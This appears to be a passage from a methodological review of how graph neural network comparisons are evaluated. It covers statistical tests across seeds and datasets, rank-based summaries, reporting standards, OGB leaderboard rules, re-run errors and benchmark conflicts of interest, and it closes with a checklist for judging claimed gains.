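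The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. It does not require the differences to be normally distributed. In the example, the sums are 15 and 0. If the models were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs would be equally likely. Only two of them, all positive and all negative, are as extreme as the observed one. The p-value is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625, even though GAT did better every time.

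With five seeds, the Wilcoxon test cannot give a significant result at the 0.05 level, however large the lead. The smallest possible p-value is 2/64 = 0.031 with six seeds and 2/1,024, or about 0.002, with ten.

With few runs, the t-test has more power than the Wilcoxon test because it assumes that the differences between methods are normally distributed. Demšar (2006) points out in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* that researchers can't check this assumption on small samples, because tests for normality have little power there. Outliers also distort the t-test more. With only a tenth of the usual training labels on Cora, PRAT scored 74.2 ± 15.0, and the paper reporting this result attributes the spread to one split on which the model started badly. If the other nine splits gave about equal scores, the bad one was nearly 50 points below them. In a t-test, that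 split would outweigh a steady lead of a point or two on the other nine, while in a Wilcoxon test it would count only as the largest of ten ranks.

Both tests compare runs in pairs. Pairing helps when the two models are run on the same random splits, although the overlap between those splits can produce the false differences that Wang and colleagues warned about. On a fixed split, pairing GCN and GAT by seed helps little, since the same seed gives two different networks unrelated initial weights.

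An interval can be too narrow if it ignores that the methods share a starting point. In the self-supervision study, seven pretraining methods beat fixed features on PubMed by an average of 0.24 points. Resampling the seeds separately for each method gave an interval from 0.04 to 0.43, which excludes zero. But for each seed, all the methods started from the same untrained network. Resampling whole seeds together widened the interval to between −0.05 and 0.54, which includes zero.

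### Correcting for several comparisons

Comparing every pair of four models takes six tests, and each additional test raises the chance of at least one false positive. Campelo and Wanner (2019) calculate in *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms* that this chance is 40% for ten independent tests at the 5% level.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/$m$, the next with 0.05/($m$ − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

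Demšar compared the standard version of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, with three tuned versions on 14 datasets. The p-values were 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. Holm's thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so two tuned versions are significantly better than the standard one. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.017 for all three comparisons, so only one tuned version is significantly better.

Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the number of seeds a Wilcoxon test needs. With six comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/6 = 0.0083, which takes at least eight seeds. With five seeds, the lowest possible corrected p-value is 6 × 0.0625 = 0.375.

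### Ten significant differences on three graphs

Da Costa and Modenesi applied these tests to GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and a transformer that attends only to neighbours. They ran each model with ten seeds on the usual splits of Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. After Holm's correction, 10 of the 18 pairwise differences were significant, and the t-test and the Wilcoxon test agreed on all 18. The table shows GCN's lead over each of the other models in percentage points, with a star marking significant differences.

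| Dataset | over GAT | over GraphSAGE | over the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.8* | 1.2* | 1.7* |
| CiteSeer | 4.3* | −0.8 | −1.7* |
| PubMed | 2.7* | 2.3* | 3.0* |

The other two significant differences are GAT's deficits on CiteSeer, 5.0 points to GraphSAGE and 6.0 to the transformer.

GCN is thus significantly better than the transformer on Cora and PubMed and significantly worse on CiteSeer. These results are compatible because each test applies only to other seeds on the same graph, split and settings. The p-values do not include the sampling error of the test set, which is more than a point for 1,000 papers. On CiteSeer, GCN beat GAT by 4.3 points in these runs, but GAT led GCN by 1.5 points on the usual split in Shchur and colleagues' study, where both models had tuned settings.

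With enough seeds, even a tiny nonzero difference becomes statistically significant. Campelo and Wanner therefore advise researchers to decide before the experiment what the smallest difference that matters in practice is. For its follow-up experiments, the self-supervision study set this threshold in advance at one point and also required an interval above zero. The transformer's 0.44-point lead on Minesweeper therefore did not count, although the seed interval excluded zero.

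### Three summaries, three winners

Researchers usually compare methods over many datasets by reducing the results to one number per method. The three most common summaries can rank the methods differently. Mean accuracy is the average of a method's accuracies. Relative accuracy, which Shchur and colleagues used, divides each accuracy by the best one on that dataset and averages the results. Average rank orders the methods on each dataset, with rank 1 for the best, and averages each method's ranks. The accuracies in this table are invented.

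| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Dataset 2 | 82 | 81 | 80 |
| Dataset 3 | 78 | 90 | 80 |
| Dataset 4 | 20 | 18 | 24 |
| Mean accuracy | 68.0 | **70.0** | 68.5 |
| Relative accuracy | 92.5 | 93.2 | **96.1** |
| Average rank | **1.75** | 2.00 | 2.25 |

Model B has the best mean because it leads by ten points on dataset 3. Model C has the best relative accuracy because it leads by four points on dataset 4, a hard dataset where four points is a sixth of the best score. Model A has the best average rank because it is first on two datasets. It leads by only one point on each, but the size of a lead does not affect the rank.

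Demšar considers it reasonable to average raw accuracy over related problems, such as databases on one disease from several hospitals, but not over unrelated ones, where one excellent or terrible score can decide the outcome. Ranks suit a mixed collection because datasets scored by accuracy, ROC-AUC or error can all enter the same average. However, ranks hide the size of the differences between methods. Among the ten methods in Shchur and colleagues' results, an MLP and logistic regression have the same average rank, 8.8, but logistic regression has a relative accuracy of 80.6% and the MLP 77.8%.

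Some papers instead count wins, or only the statistically significant ones. Demšar objects to counting only significant wins. If one algorithm beat another on each of 1,000 datasets, but never significantly, it would be credited with no wins, even though 1,000 wins out of 1,000 are very unlikely to be luck.

### The Friedman test and the critical difference

Average ranks also vary by chance. The Friedman test checks whether the ranks of $k$ methods on $N$ datasets differ more than they would if all the methods were equally good. Da Costa and Modenesi applied it to ten tasks, one from each of ten research areas, including Cora, MUTAG, a knowledge graph and a network of European roads. Rank 1 is best. GraphSAGE averaged 2.10, GCN 2.40, the transformer 2.60 and GAT 2.90. With $\bar r_i$ for the average rank of method $i$, the test statistic is

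$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\Big[\sum_i \bar r_i^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\Big] = 6 \times (25.34 - 25) = 2.04.$$

With four methods, the Friedman statistic must exceed 7.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is 0.56, so ranks this uneven would be common among four equally good methods. Demšar recommends a corrected version because the original is too conservative. The corrected statistic is 0.66, also far below its threshold of 2.96.

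When the Friedman test is significant, researchers can use the Nemenyi test to find out which methods differ. Two methods differ significantly if the gap between their average ranks is at least the critical difference,

$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}} = 2.569 \times \sqrt{\frac{4 \times 5}{6 \times 10}} = 1.48.$$

The factor $q$ comes from a table and depends on the number of methods. For four methods at the 5% level it is 2.569, which already corrects for making all six pairwise comparisons. The largest gap in average rank among the four GNNs is 0.80, between GraphSAGE and GAT, so no model is significantly better than another. Papers often show such results in a critical difference diagram, which places the methods along a line by average rank and joins those that do not differ significantly.

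$N$ must be the number of datasets, not the number of runs, because ten runs on Cora don't show how a model would perform on a road network. If da Costa and Modenesi had ranked the models separately for each of the ten seeds and counted 100 results, the critical difference would have shrunk to 0.47, and a gap of 0.80 would have looked significant. Campelo and Wanner call this error pseudoreplication.

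### How many datasets a small gap needs

Solving the formula for $N$ gives the number of datasets at which a gap of 0.80 ranks equals the critical difference:

$$N = \frac{q^2\,k(k+1)}{6 \times 0.80^2} = \frac{6.60 \times 20}{3.84} = 34.4.$$

So about 35 datasets would be needed. The Friedman test would need 39 if the average ranks stayed the same. A new study would need more than that to detect the gap reliably, because the measured gap varies around the true one. If the true gap were exactly 0.80, a study with 35 datasets would measure a smaller gap about half the time and fail to detect the difference. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 60 datasets.

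A researcher who decides in advance to compare only the new method with each of three older ones needs three comparisons instead of six. The factor $q$ then falls to 2.394, and 30 datasets are enough for a gap of 0.80 to reach the threshold.

Few GNN studies are this large. Luo and colleagues retuned classic GNNs on 18 datasets, and von Moos and colleagues used 26 in their decision-tree study. With four methods and only the three citation networks, the critical difference is 2.71 ranks and the largest possible gap is 3, so two methods differ significantly only if one comes first on all three datasets and the other comes last on all three. Adding datasets helps only if they are different enough to count separately and were not chosen to suit the new method.

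### What the GraphNetz result supports

Da Costa and Modenesi conclude that differences between standard GNNs "dissolve" at typical sample sizes. But failing to find a difference does not show that the models are equal, and ten datasets are too few to rule out a large difference. The measured gap between GAT and GraphSAGE, plus or minus the critical difference, ranges from −0.68 to 2.28 ranks. GAT could therefore be slightly better than GraphSAGE on average, or more than two ranks worse, where the largest possible gap is three.

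To show that two models are about equal, a study would have to choose a margin too small to matter and test enough datasets for the whole interval around the measured gap to fit within that margin. For a margin of half a rank, the critical difference would have to be below 0.5, which takes at least 88 datasets even if the measured gap is zero.

The averages also hide large differences within tasks. On a map of connections between internet networks, GCN reached a ROC-AUC of 96.7 and the transformer 59.8. GAT came first on three tasks and last on five. GCN came first on four, more than any other model, while GraphSAGE, which has the best average rank, came first on only one. The choice of model may therefore matter a great deal for a particular graph.

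Several of the ranks mean little because the models had hardly learned the tasks. All models used the same learning rate and width, without tuning, and da Costa and Modenesi kept training short enough for a laptop. After four epochs on images of handwritten digits turned into graphs, the four models scored between 10.3% and 13.7%, where guessing gives about 10%. On the road network, three of the four had a ROC-AUC of 52 or 53, close to the 50 expected from guessing. Each of these two tasks counts as much as Cora in the average rank. Without them, GCN moves into first place with an average rank of 2.00, against 2.13 for GraphSAGE. The largest gap between average ranks grows to 1.13, but it is still not significant because the critical difference for eight tasks is 1.66.

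The paper generally describes its scores as test results, but those for the two graph classification tasks are validation accuracies. This matters less than usual because Da Costa and Modenesi fixed the settings and the number of epochs in advance, so they did not use the validation data to choose a model, and the scores have no selection bias. The lack of tuning is a more serious flaw, because identical settings can favour one model or lower the scores of all four. Seven of the ten tasks are link prediction, so the averages are weak evidence about node classification.

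Other comparisons of GNN layers have found significant differences. In *How Much Does Message Passing Matter?*, Mills, DeFrates and Kim (2026) took four existing models that predict a neural network's performance from a graph of its design. They replaced the message-passing layer in each with ten alternatives and an MLP in turn, and left everything else unchanged. For the two models that use several training set sizes per dataset, they averaged the ranks over those sizes, which avoids pseudoreplication within a dataset and left 16 combinations of model and dataset.

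The Friedman test gave a p-value of 0.0005. GEN, a GCN variant for deep networks, had the best average rank, 3.12, and the runner-up had 4.94. But with 11 layers compared, the critical difference is about 3.8 ranks, so GEN was significantly better only than the MLP, GCN and one version of GAT. The results are strong evidence that the choice of layer matters for these tasks, but they only weakly support choosing one of the better layers over another. Some datasets appear in more than one of the 16 combinations, which makes the test somewhat too likely to find significant differences, though Mills and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they gave each dataset equal weight.

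### Ranks depend on the other methods in the table

A method's average rank can change when other methods are added or removed, even if no score changes. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) argues that this makes the Nemenyi test and similar tests unsuitable. In the paper's example, methods A and B are tested on 20 datasets. A scores 50 and B scores 80 on ten of them, and the scores are reversed on the other ten. No test on these two methods alone could find a difference, and the p-value is 1.

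Then Benavoli and colleagues add three more methods. On the first ten datasets, all three fall between B and A, so B ranks first and A fifth. On the other ten, two of the new methods beat both A and B, and the third loses to both, so A ranks third and B fourth. The average ranks are now 4.0 for A and 2.5 for B. The gap of 1.5 is larger than the critical difference of 1.4, so B counts as significantly better than A, even though it beats A on only half of the datasets.

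In an ordinary GNN paper, including several weaker variants of a new model in the table can widen its gap in average rank over an older baseline without any evidence that the new model is better. On datasets where the new model wins, the variants may also beat the baseline and push it down several places. Where the baseline wins, the new model is still second.

Comparing more methods can also hide a real difference between two of them, because the critical difference grows with the number of methods. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, a test on two methods alone detected a true difference 94% of the time. After they added three much better methods, the test based on average ranks detected it less than 5% of the time.

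Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of models separately, with the Wilcoxon test or the sign test, and then correcting for the number of pairs. The sign test only counts wins, so it also works when the datasets use different measures. In the GraphNetz results, GraphSAGE beat GAT on seven of ten tasks. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 34% of the time, and this figure doesn't depend on which other models are in the table. Da Costa and Modenesi cite Benavoli and colleagues' paper to support using the Wilcoxon test to compare seeds, but they still use average ranks to compare models across tasks.

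The choice of test can change which differences are significant, even after correction for multiple comparisons. *Aggregation Dispersion* (2026) proposes a measure of oversmoothing, the tendency of deep GNNs to give all nodes similar vectors, and compares it with seven others on 11 datasets. The new measure was significantly better than two of the seven in tests on average ranks with Holm's correction, but better than only one in Wilcoxon tests with the same correction. A difference that is significant under one reasonable test but not another is weak evidence, and readers can discount it only if the paper reports both results, as this one does.

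Pairwise tests still need many datasets. If a new method beats a baseline on all three citation networks, the Wilcoxon p-value is only 2/8 = 0.25. With five baselines, the method must beat each one on at least eight datasets, and lose on none, before all five corrected p-values can fall below 0.05.

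## Report the comparison, and judge an independent re-run

Most results tables give only a mean and a ± for each method, which is not enough for a paired test. Suppose two methods run on the same ten splits, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and one leads by 0.5 points on average. With only these numbers, a reader must treat the runs as unrelated and gets $t = 0.5/(1.5\sqrt{2/10}) \approx 0.75$, far from significant. If the paper also lists all 20 scores, the reader can subtract them split by split. If the ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, $t = 0.5/(0.6/\sqrt{10}) \approx 2.6$, above the significance threshold of 2.26.

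### What to publish

| Item | What it lets others do |
|---|---|
| Split files | test on exactly the same nodes or graphs |
| Search ranges, and the number of configurations actually tried for each method | see whether the methods had equal chances |
| Rule for choosing the configuration and the epoch | check that test data played no part |
| Validation score beside each test score | repeat the choice |
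| Seeds and the score of every run | run paired tests and find failed runs |
| Code for all methods, at a fixed version | look for errors that the paper does not mention |

Podstawski ran into several of these gaps when comparing baselines that need little compute with published methods based on language models. The comparison covers only three studies, because it needed splits that an outsider could recover. For one of them, Podstawski rebuilt the splits from seeds in the released code and could say only that they probably match the originals. Podstawski also had to drop one task because the released code could not read its own split file. Another paper gave no standard deviation, so nobody can test its margins. Two of the three studies divided by $n$ instead of $n-1$ when computing the standard deviation, which makes it 13% too small with four runs.

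Reading the code revealed tuning and evaluation choices that the papers' tables could not show. One project chose the learning rate and weight penalty that gave the highest mean test accuracy. When Podstawski applied the same rule to three simpler models, it raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average and 0.9 at most. Another project scored its language models on 1,000 sampled test nodes but its GNNs on the whole test set. But released code may differ from the code that produced the published tables, so these findings are reasons for caution about the numbers, not proof that they are wrong. Researchers can remove the uncertainty about which code produced their results by naming the exact version they ran.

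A dated log of decisions also helps. Podstawski wrote the protocol before the pilot runs and recorded later changes, including two reporting rules adopted after looking at interim results. Readers can discount those two rules.

### A reporting standard with four axes

Kurashkin, Tynchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Rigor from Graph Neural Networks to Graph Foundation Models*, reviewed 150 studies and read 51 of them in full. Only two of the 25 studies they considered methodologically central applied a formal significance test between methods. That count reflects how rarely the studies test for significance more than how good their evidence is, since a significant difference over ten seeds may disappear on another split. But when a study reports neither a test nor per-run scores, readers can't tell a small gain from noise.

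The review proposes a minimum reporting standard, a checklist with four axes:

- Statistical rigour covers seeds, the spread of the scores and formal tests.
- Baseline fairness requires trivial and structure-agnostic baselines, tuned with the same budget as the new method.
- Data integrity covers leakage, duplicates, the choice of negatives in link prediction, and contamination, such as test data in a pretraining set.
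- Claim integrity concerns whether the gain survives fair tuning and appears on benchmarks that can tell methods apart.

Kurashkin and colleagues expect the checklist to take authors and reviewers almost no effort. Filling it in is easy, but tuning baselines to parity can take weeks of computing. They also attribute the failures solely to saturated benchmarks, which no longer separate good methods from bad. This explanation fits Cora better than Roman-Empire, where scores range widely and the problem was a weak baseline.

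### The Open Graph Benchmark's submission rules

The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB) has asked for much of this information for years. According to OGB's *Leaderboards*, entrants must submit the mean and standard deviation of the test score over ten seeds, or three for its largest node classification dataset. They must either use seeds 0 to 9 or leave the seeds unfixed, which makes it harder to pick lucky seeds. They also submit the validation score, the number of parameters, the hardware, a paper or technical report, and public code with the commands to run it. Entrants also state whether the method's developers wrote the implementation.

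Entrants to the OGB leaderboard must list every hyperparameter value they tried and mark the ones they chose. OGB's example lists two learning rates, two depths, two widths and two dropout rates, which make 16 combinations. But the leaderboard does not display this list, so a reader cannot see whether an entry came from 16 trials or 1,600.

OGB's *Rules for the Experimental Protocol* let entrants use validation labels for ordinary tuning, but not as model input or for a gradient-based search. Entrants may not, for example, turn 500 validation labels into 500 extra settings. The one exception is ogbl-collab, where a model may also train on the validation edges once the settings are fixed.

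Extra columns, such as parameter count, can change how a ranking looks. On one OGB leaderboard, the top entry has a ROC-AUC of 0.8476 ± 0.0002 with 993 million parameters, and the next has 0.8475 ± 0.0003 with 5.9 million. In a table of scores alone, the top entry would look like a new record, even though the two are tied.

### Hidden test sets

OGB's ordinary leaderboards still rely on trust, because the test labels are public and entrants compute their own scores. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues propose a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, with hidden test sets like those on the website Kaggle. Entrants would upload predictions, and the organisers would score them.

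OGB already does this for three very large datasets in its large-scale challenge. In the 2022 competition, OGB accepted only files saved by its own program and disqualified entries if the file had been changed in any way, even renamed. It splits the hidden molecules of PCQM4Mv2 into test-dev, for the standing leaderboard, and test-challenge, for the competition, so people who tune to the leaderboard can't tune to the data that decide the winner. OGB also requires public code and a technical report, and entrants cannot delete an entry once it is public. For PCQM4Mv2, a model must process about 147,000 molecules within four hours on one graphics card, compared with about a minute for the baseline GNN.

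Hidden labels make it much harder to choose an epoch or a configuration on test data, but people can sometimes find the labels elsewhere. The OGB team has released the texts behind two of the three datasets, and admits that this makes the labels easier to look up in public databases. It bans leaderboard entries from using the texts because a language model may have seen the test data in training. To detect outright cheating, it relies partly on the public code.

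A hidden test set doesn't produce a strong baseline either. The outdated GINE score on PCQM4Mv2 came from this same challenge. Competitions also rank whole systems, so a win by an entry that combines several models is little evidence of which component helped, which is what a paper proposing a new layer has to show.

### When the re-run is at fault

Re-evaluations of other people's methods can contain mistakes too. Podstawski found one in the released code of Petkar and colleagues, who had concluded that Cora's citations suffice to classify its papers. Their text-only models scored between 28.7% and 29.7%. The code took each paper's text from one file and its label from another file with a different order, and the labels in the two files matched for only 18.4% of the papers. A simple word-frequency classifier scored 29.1% with this data loader and 80.9% once Podstawski had matched texts to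 labels. Always guessing the largest topic gives 30.4%, so the lower text-only scores should have raised suspicion. Podstawski could not establish whether the published scores came from this loader.

A re-run can also lower a model's score by using settings that don't suit it. When Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested bare GNNs on Roman-Empire, they kept the hyperparameters chosen for the fuller networks. GAT's accuracy fell from 80.87% to 51.05%, but some of that drop may be due to hyperparameters that no longer suited the smaller network. BUDDY's collapse on ogbl-ddi may likewise be partly due to the re-run's changes to its training recipe.

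The easiest protection is to reproduce a known score before testing anything new. Podstawski did this by running a GCN on the usual splits of Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, and got 81.9%, 70.8% and 79.2%, against published values of 81.5%, 70.3% and 79.0%. This checks the training and scoring code but not each data loader, which is where the Cora error was. A re-run should therefore reproduce at least one score per dataset, preferably with the original developers' code.

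### A benchmark of sheaf neural networks

Fiorini, Coppola and Liò (2026), in *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks*, show how much care a benchmark can take and still leave its main comparison open. A GCN multiplies each neighbour's vector by a single positive number. A sheaf neural network instead learns a small matrix for each end of each edge, and the message from $v$ to $u$ is, in outline,

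$$m_{uv} = F_u^\top F_v\,x_v.$$

If the matrices are the single numbers $F_u = 1$ and $F_v = -1$, the neighbour's value arrives with its sign reversed, which could help when linked nodes tend to differ. Earlier papers had tested these networks almost only on node classification within one graph. Fiorini and colleagues tested them on the 14 datasets from Luo and colleagues' 2025 study of enhanced classic GNNs (GNN+).

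They reused that study's training code, splits, feature encoders and learning-rate schedule, and replaced only the message-passing layer. They set each network's width to keep its parameter count close to the reference models'. Using the whole collection kept them from picking favourable datasets.

The search had two stages. In the screening stage, they trained two kinds of sheaf network with three types of matrix, three matrix sizes and eight versions of the surrounding components. After they excluded duplicates and networks over the parameter limit, this left 1,890 runs, each with one seed and shortened training. In the confirmation stage, they trained the configuration with the best validation score for each kind of network on each dataset, at full length and with five seeds. They also added a third kind, SANv2, which used the settings of the kind it modifies.

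The table compares the best of the three sheaf networks with the best score that Fiorini and colleagues quote from earlier work.

| Dataset (measure) | Screening epochs | Best sheaf network | Best quoted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN (accuracy) | 20 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| CLUSTER (accuracy) | 10 | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| Peptides-func (average precision) | 50 | 63.8 | 72.6 |
| PascalVOC-SP (F1) | 20 | 33.2 | 45.6 |
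| ZINC (error, lower is better) | 200 | 0.088 | 0.057 |
| ogbg-ppa (accuracy) | 10 | 67.5 | 82.6 |

The sheaf networks did not reach the best quoted score on any dataset. Liò co-wrote the papers that introduced both screened networks, so the benchmark is not independent. But a negative result is more believable from people who had reason to hope the networks would do well.

Still, the sheaf networks received less tuning than the baselines. The search covered at most 72 configurations per network on each dataset and never varied the learning rate, the depth or the dropout rate, which Luo and colleagues had tuned for other models. Fiorini and colleagues attribute any difference to the architecture because everything else is the same, but identical settings don't guarantee that the architecture is the cause. In their own results on ogbg-ppa, for example, the sheaf networks with batch normalisation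 fitted the training data but reached at most 11% on the validation data. The inherited code could only switch normalisation on or off, so the final models ran without any, and nobody tried another type.

The short screening runs may also have understated the value of dropout. Removing it improved the average score on all 14 datasets, and Fiorini and colleagues attribute this to the learned matrices acting as a regulariser. But dropout mainly prevents memorising, which tends to set in late, and most screening runs lasted 50 epochs or fewer. Ten of the 14 full-length NSD models had no dropout, and the paper does not report results for the same models with dropout. Choosing models from single runs also adds noise. On ogbg-molhiv, the selected NSD model has no residual connections, although removing them lowered the average score on every dataset.

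Matching the number of parameters also has a drawback. Sheaf layers use many parameters for their matrices, so their vectors must be smaller. On COCO-SP, SANv2 had only 20 numbers per node. Researchers disagree about such limits. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues think a ceiling of 500,000 parameters makes little sense now that models improve with size, but in the same paper they want a fixed size limit for the heterophilous graphs.

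Fiorini and colleagues also state that they quote the baseline scores without rerunning the models. This is reasonable for the GNN+ models, whose scores came from the same code, but the transformers' scores come from their own papers, which used different code and hyperparameter searches.

Their comparisons among the sheaf networks are stronger, because all of these had the same treatment. They ranked configurations within each dataset and applied Wilcoxon tests across the 14 datasets, so extra runs did not count as extra datasets. The type of matrix explained 12.2% of the variation in scores, while the choice between the two screened kinds of network, NSD and SAN, explained 0.2%. But NSD beat SAN when both had all the surrounding components, and SAN beat NSD without them. A ranking of layers may therefore hold only for the components around them.

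Fiorini and colleagues plan to release the code when a venue accepts the paper. Until then, outsiders cannot check the new implementation.

### Critics who also build benchmarks

The critical papers often share authors. Ten of the twelve people who wrote Bechler-Speicher and colleagues' position paper also co-wrote GraphBench, the collection that Stoll and colleagues offer as a better alternative. Tönshoff, who led the 2023 rerun of the Long Range Graph Benchmark, co-wrote both. Ritzert co-wrote that rerun and built the leaderboard of published results.

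Expertise explains much of the overlap between people who criticize benchmarks and people who build them, since knowing where benchmarks fail helps in building new ones. But a new benchmark attracts more users if the old ones look useless, and several papers by the same group are not independent confirmations.

The 2026 evaluation of pretrained graph models has a more direct conflict of interest. Platonov and three coauthors also developed GraphPFN, which came first on all ten datasets, and three of the four built the datasets. GraphPFN's first place is therefore self-reported. Their broader finding that models of this type can beat tuned GNNs has some support from TAG, which other researchers developed. Without any training on the new datasets, TAG narrowly beat the best GNN on three of four classification datasets and lost by 15 points on the fourth.

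Anyone can verify some criticisms directly, for example by counting the duplicate pages in the Squirrel dataset or checking whether scoring code leaves self-loops in the list. Claims that depend on a tuning search require more trust in whoever ran it, so they are much safer when an unconnected group reaches the same result.

### What a fair comparison costs

Large comparisons, such as the one by Errica and colleagues with its 47,000 training runs, take a lot of computing time. Platonov and colleagues published their computing times for six of their ten datasets. These add up to about 1,000 hours for 100 trials of each of eight GNNs, or six weeks on one graphics card. The hm-prices dataset alone took about 420 of those hours.

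Repeated final runs take little compute compared with tuning. In the most compute-intensive case, GraphSAGE on hm-prices, tuning took 7.6 days and one training run with the chosen settings took 1.7 hours. Ten final runs would add 17 hours, less than a tenth of the tuning time, so lengthy tuning does not justify using only three seeds.

Screening with short runs works best if more than one candidate advances to full training. Suppose a search has 72 configurations and each short run takes a tenth of the full time. Screening them all takes as much compute as 7.2 full runs, and training the best five at full length with three seeds each adds 15, for a total of about 22 full runs instead of 72. If the short runs rank the wrong configuration first, the other four can still overtake it.

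Researchers can also limit the search to the components that matter most. In the sheaf benchmark, using one fixed layer on all datasets and searching only the eight versions of the other components scored 0.991 on a scale where the best is 1, almost the same as searching all 144 combinations. Fiorini and colleagues picked that layer after seeing the results on the same datasets, so the saving may be smaller on new ones.

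Researchers can save even more compute by publishing tuned configurations and saved predictions, so that the next group can rerun one model per dataset as a check and copy the rest. Software can take over some of the routine work, which is why da Costa and Modenesi describe statistical rigour as partly a tooling problem. Baselines that need little compute, such as decision trees or an MLP, should come first, because if one of them matches the new method, the large search may not be worth running.

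### Questions for judging a claim

The first seven questions apply to a claimed gain and are listed roughly from easiest to hardest for a reader to answer. To judge a claimed failure to replicate, a reader should ask the same seven questions about the re-run, and then the last five.

1. Have several other papers reported clearly better scores for the baselines on the same split?
2. Does a tuned model without edges do clearly worse on these datasets?
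3. Who chose the datasets, and how many different kinds of graph do they cover?
4. Did test data influence any choice, including the epoch?
5. How many configurations did each method get, and did the baselines get the same extra components as the new model?
6. Did all methods have the same inputs, prediction head, negatives and scoring code?
7. Is the gain larger than the variation between splits, and does it recur on enough datasets?
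8. What failed to recur: the score, the order of the methods or the margin over the baseline?
9. Did the critics' code first reproduce a published score on the same dataset?
10. Did they use the original training recipe, and if they changed it, did they retune the method?
11. Did the new method get as thorough a search as the old ones, and which scores did the critics copy?
12. Do the critics have a competing method or benchmark, and has an unconnected group found the same?
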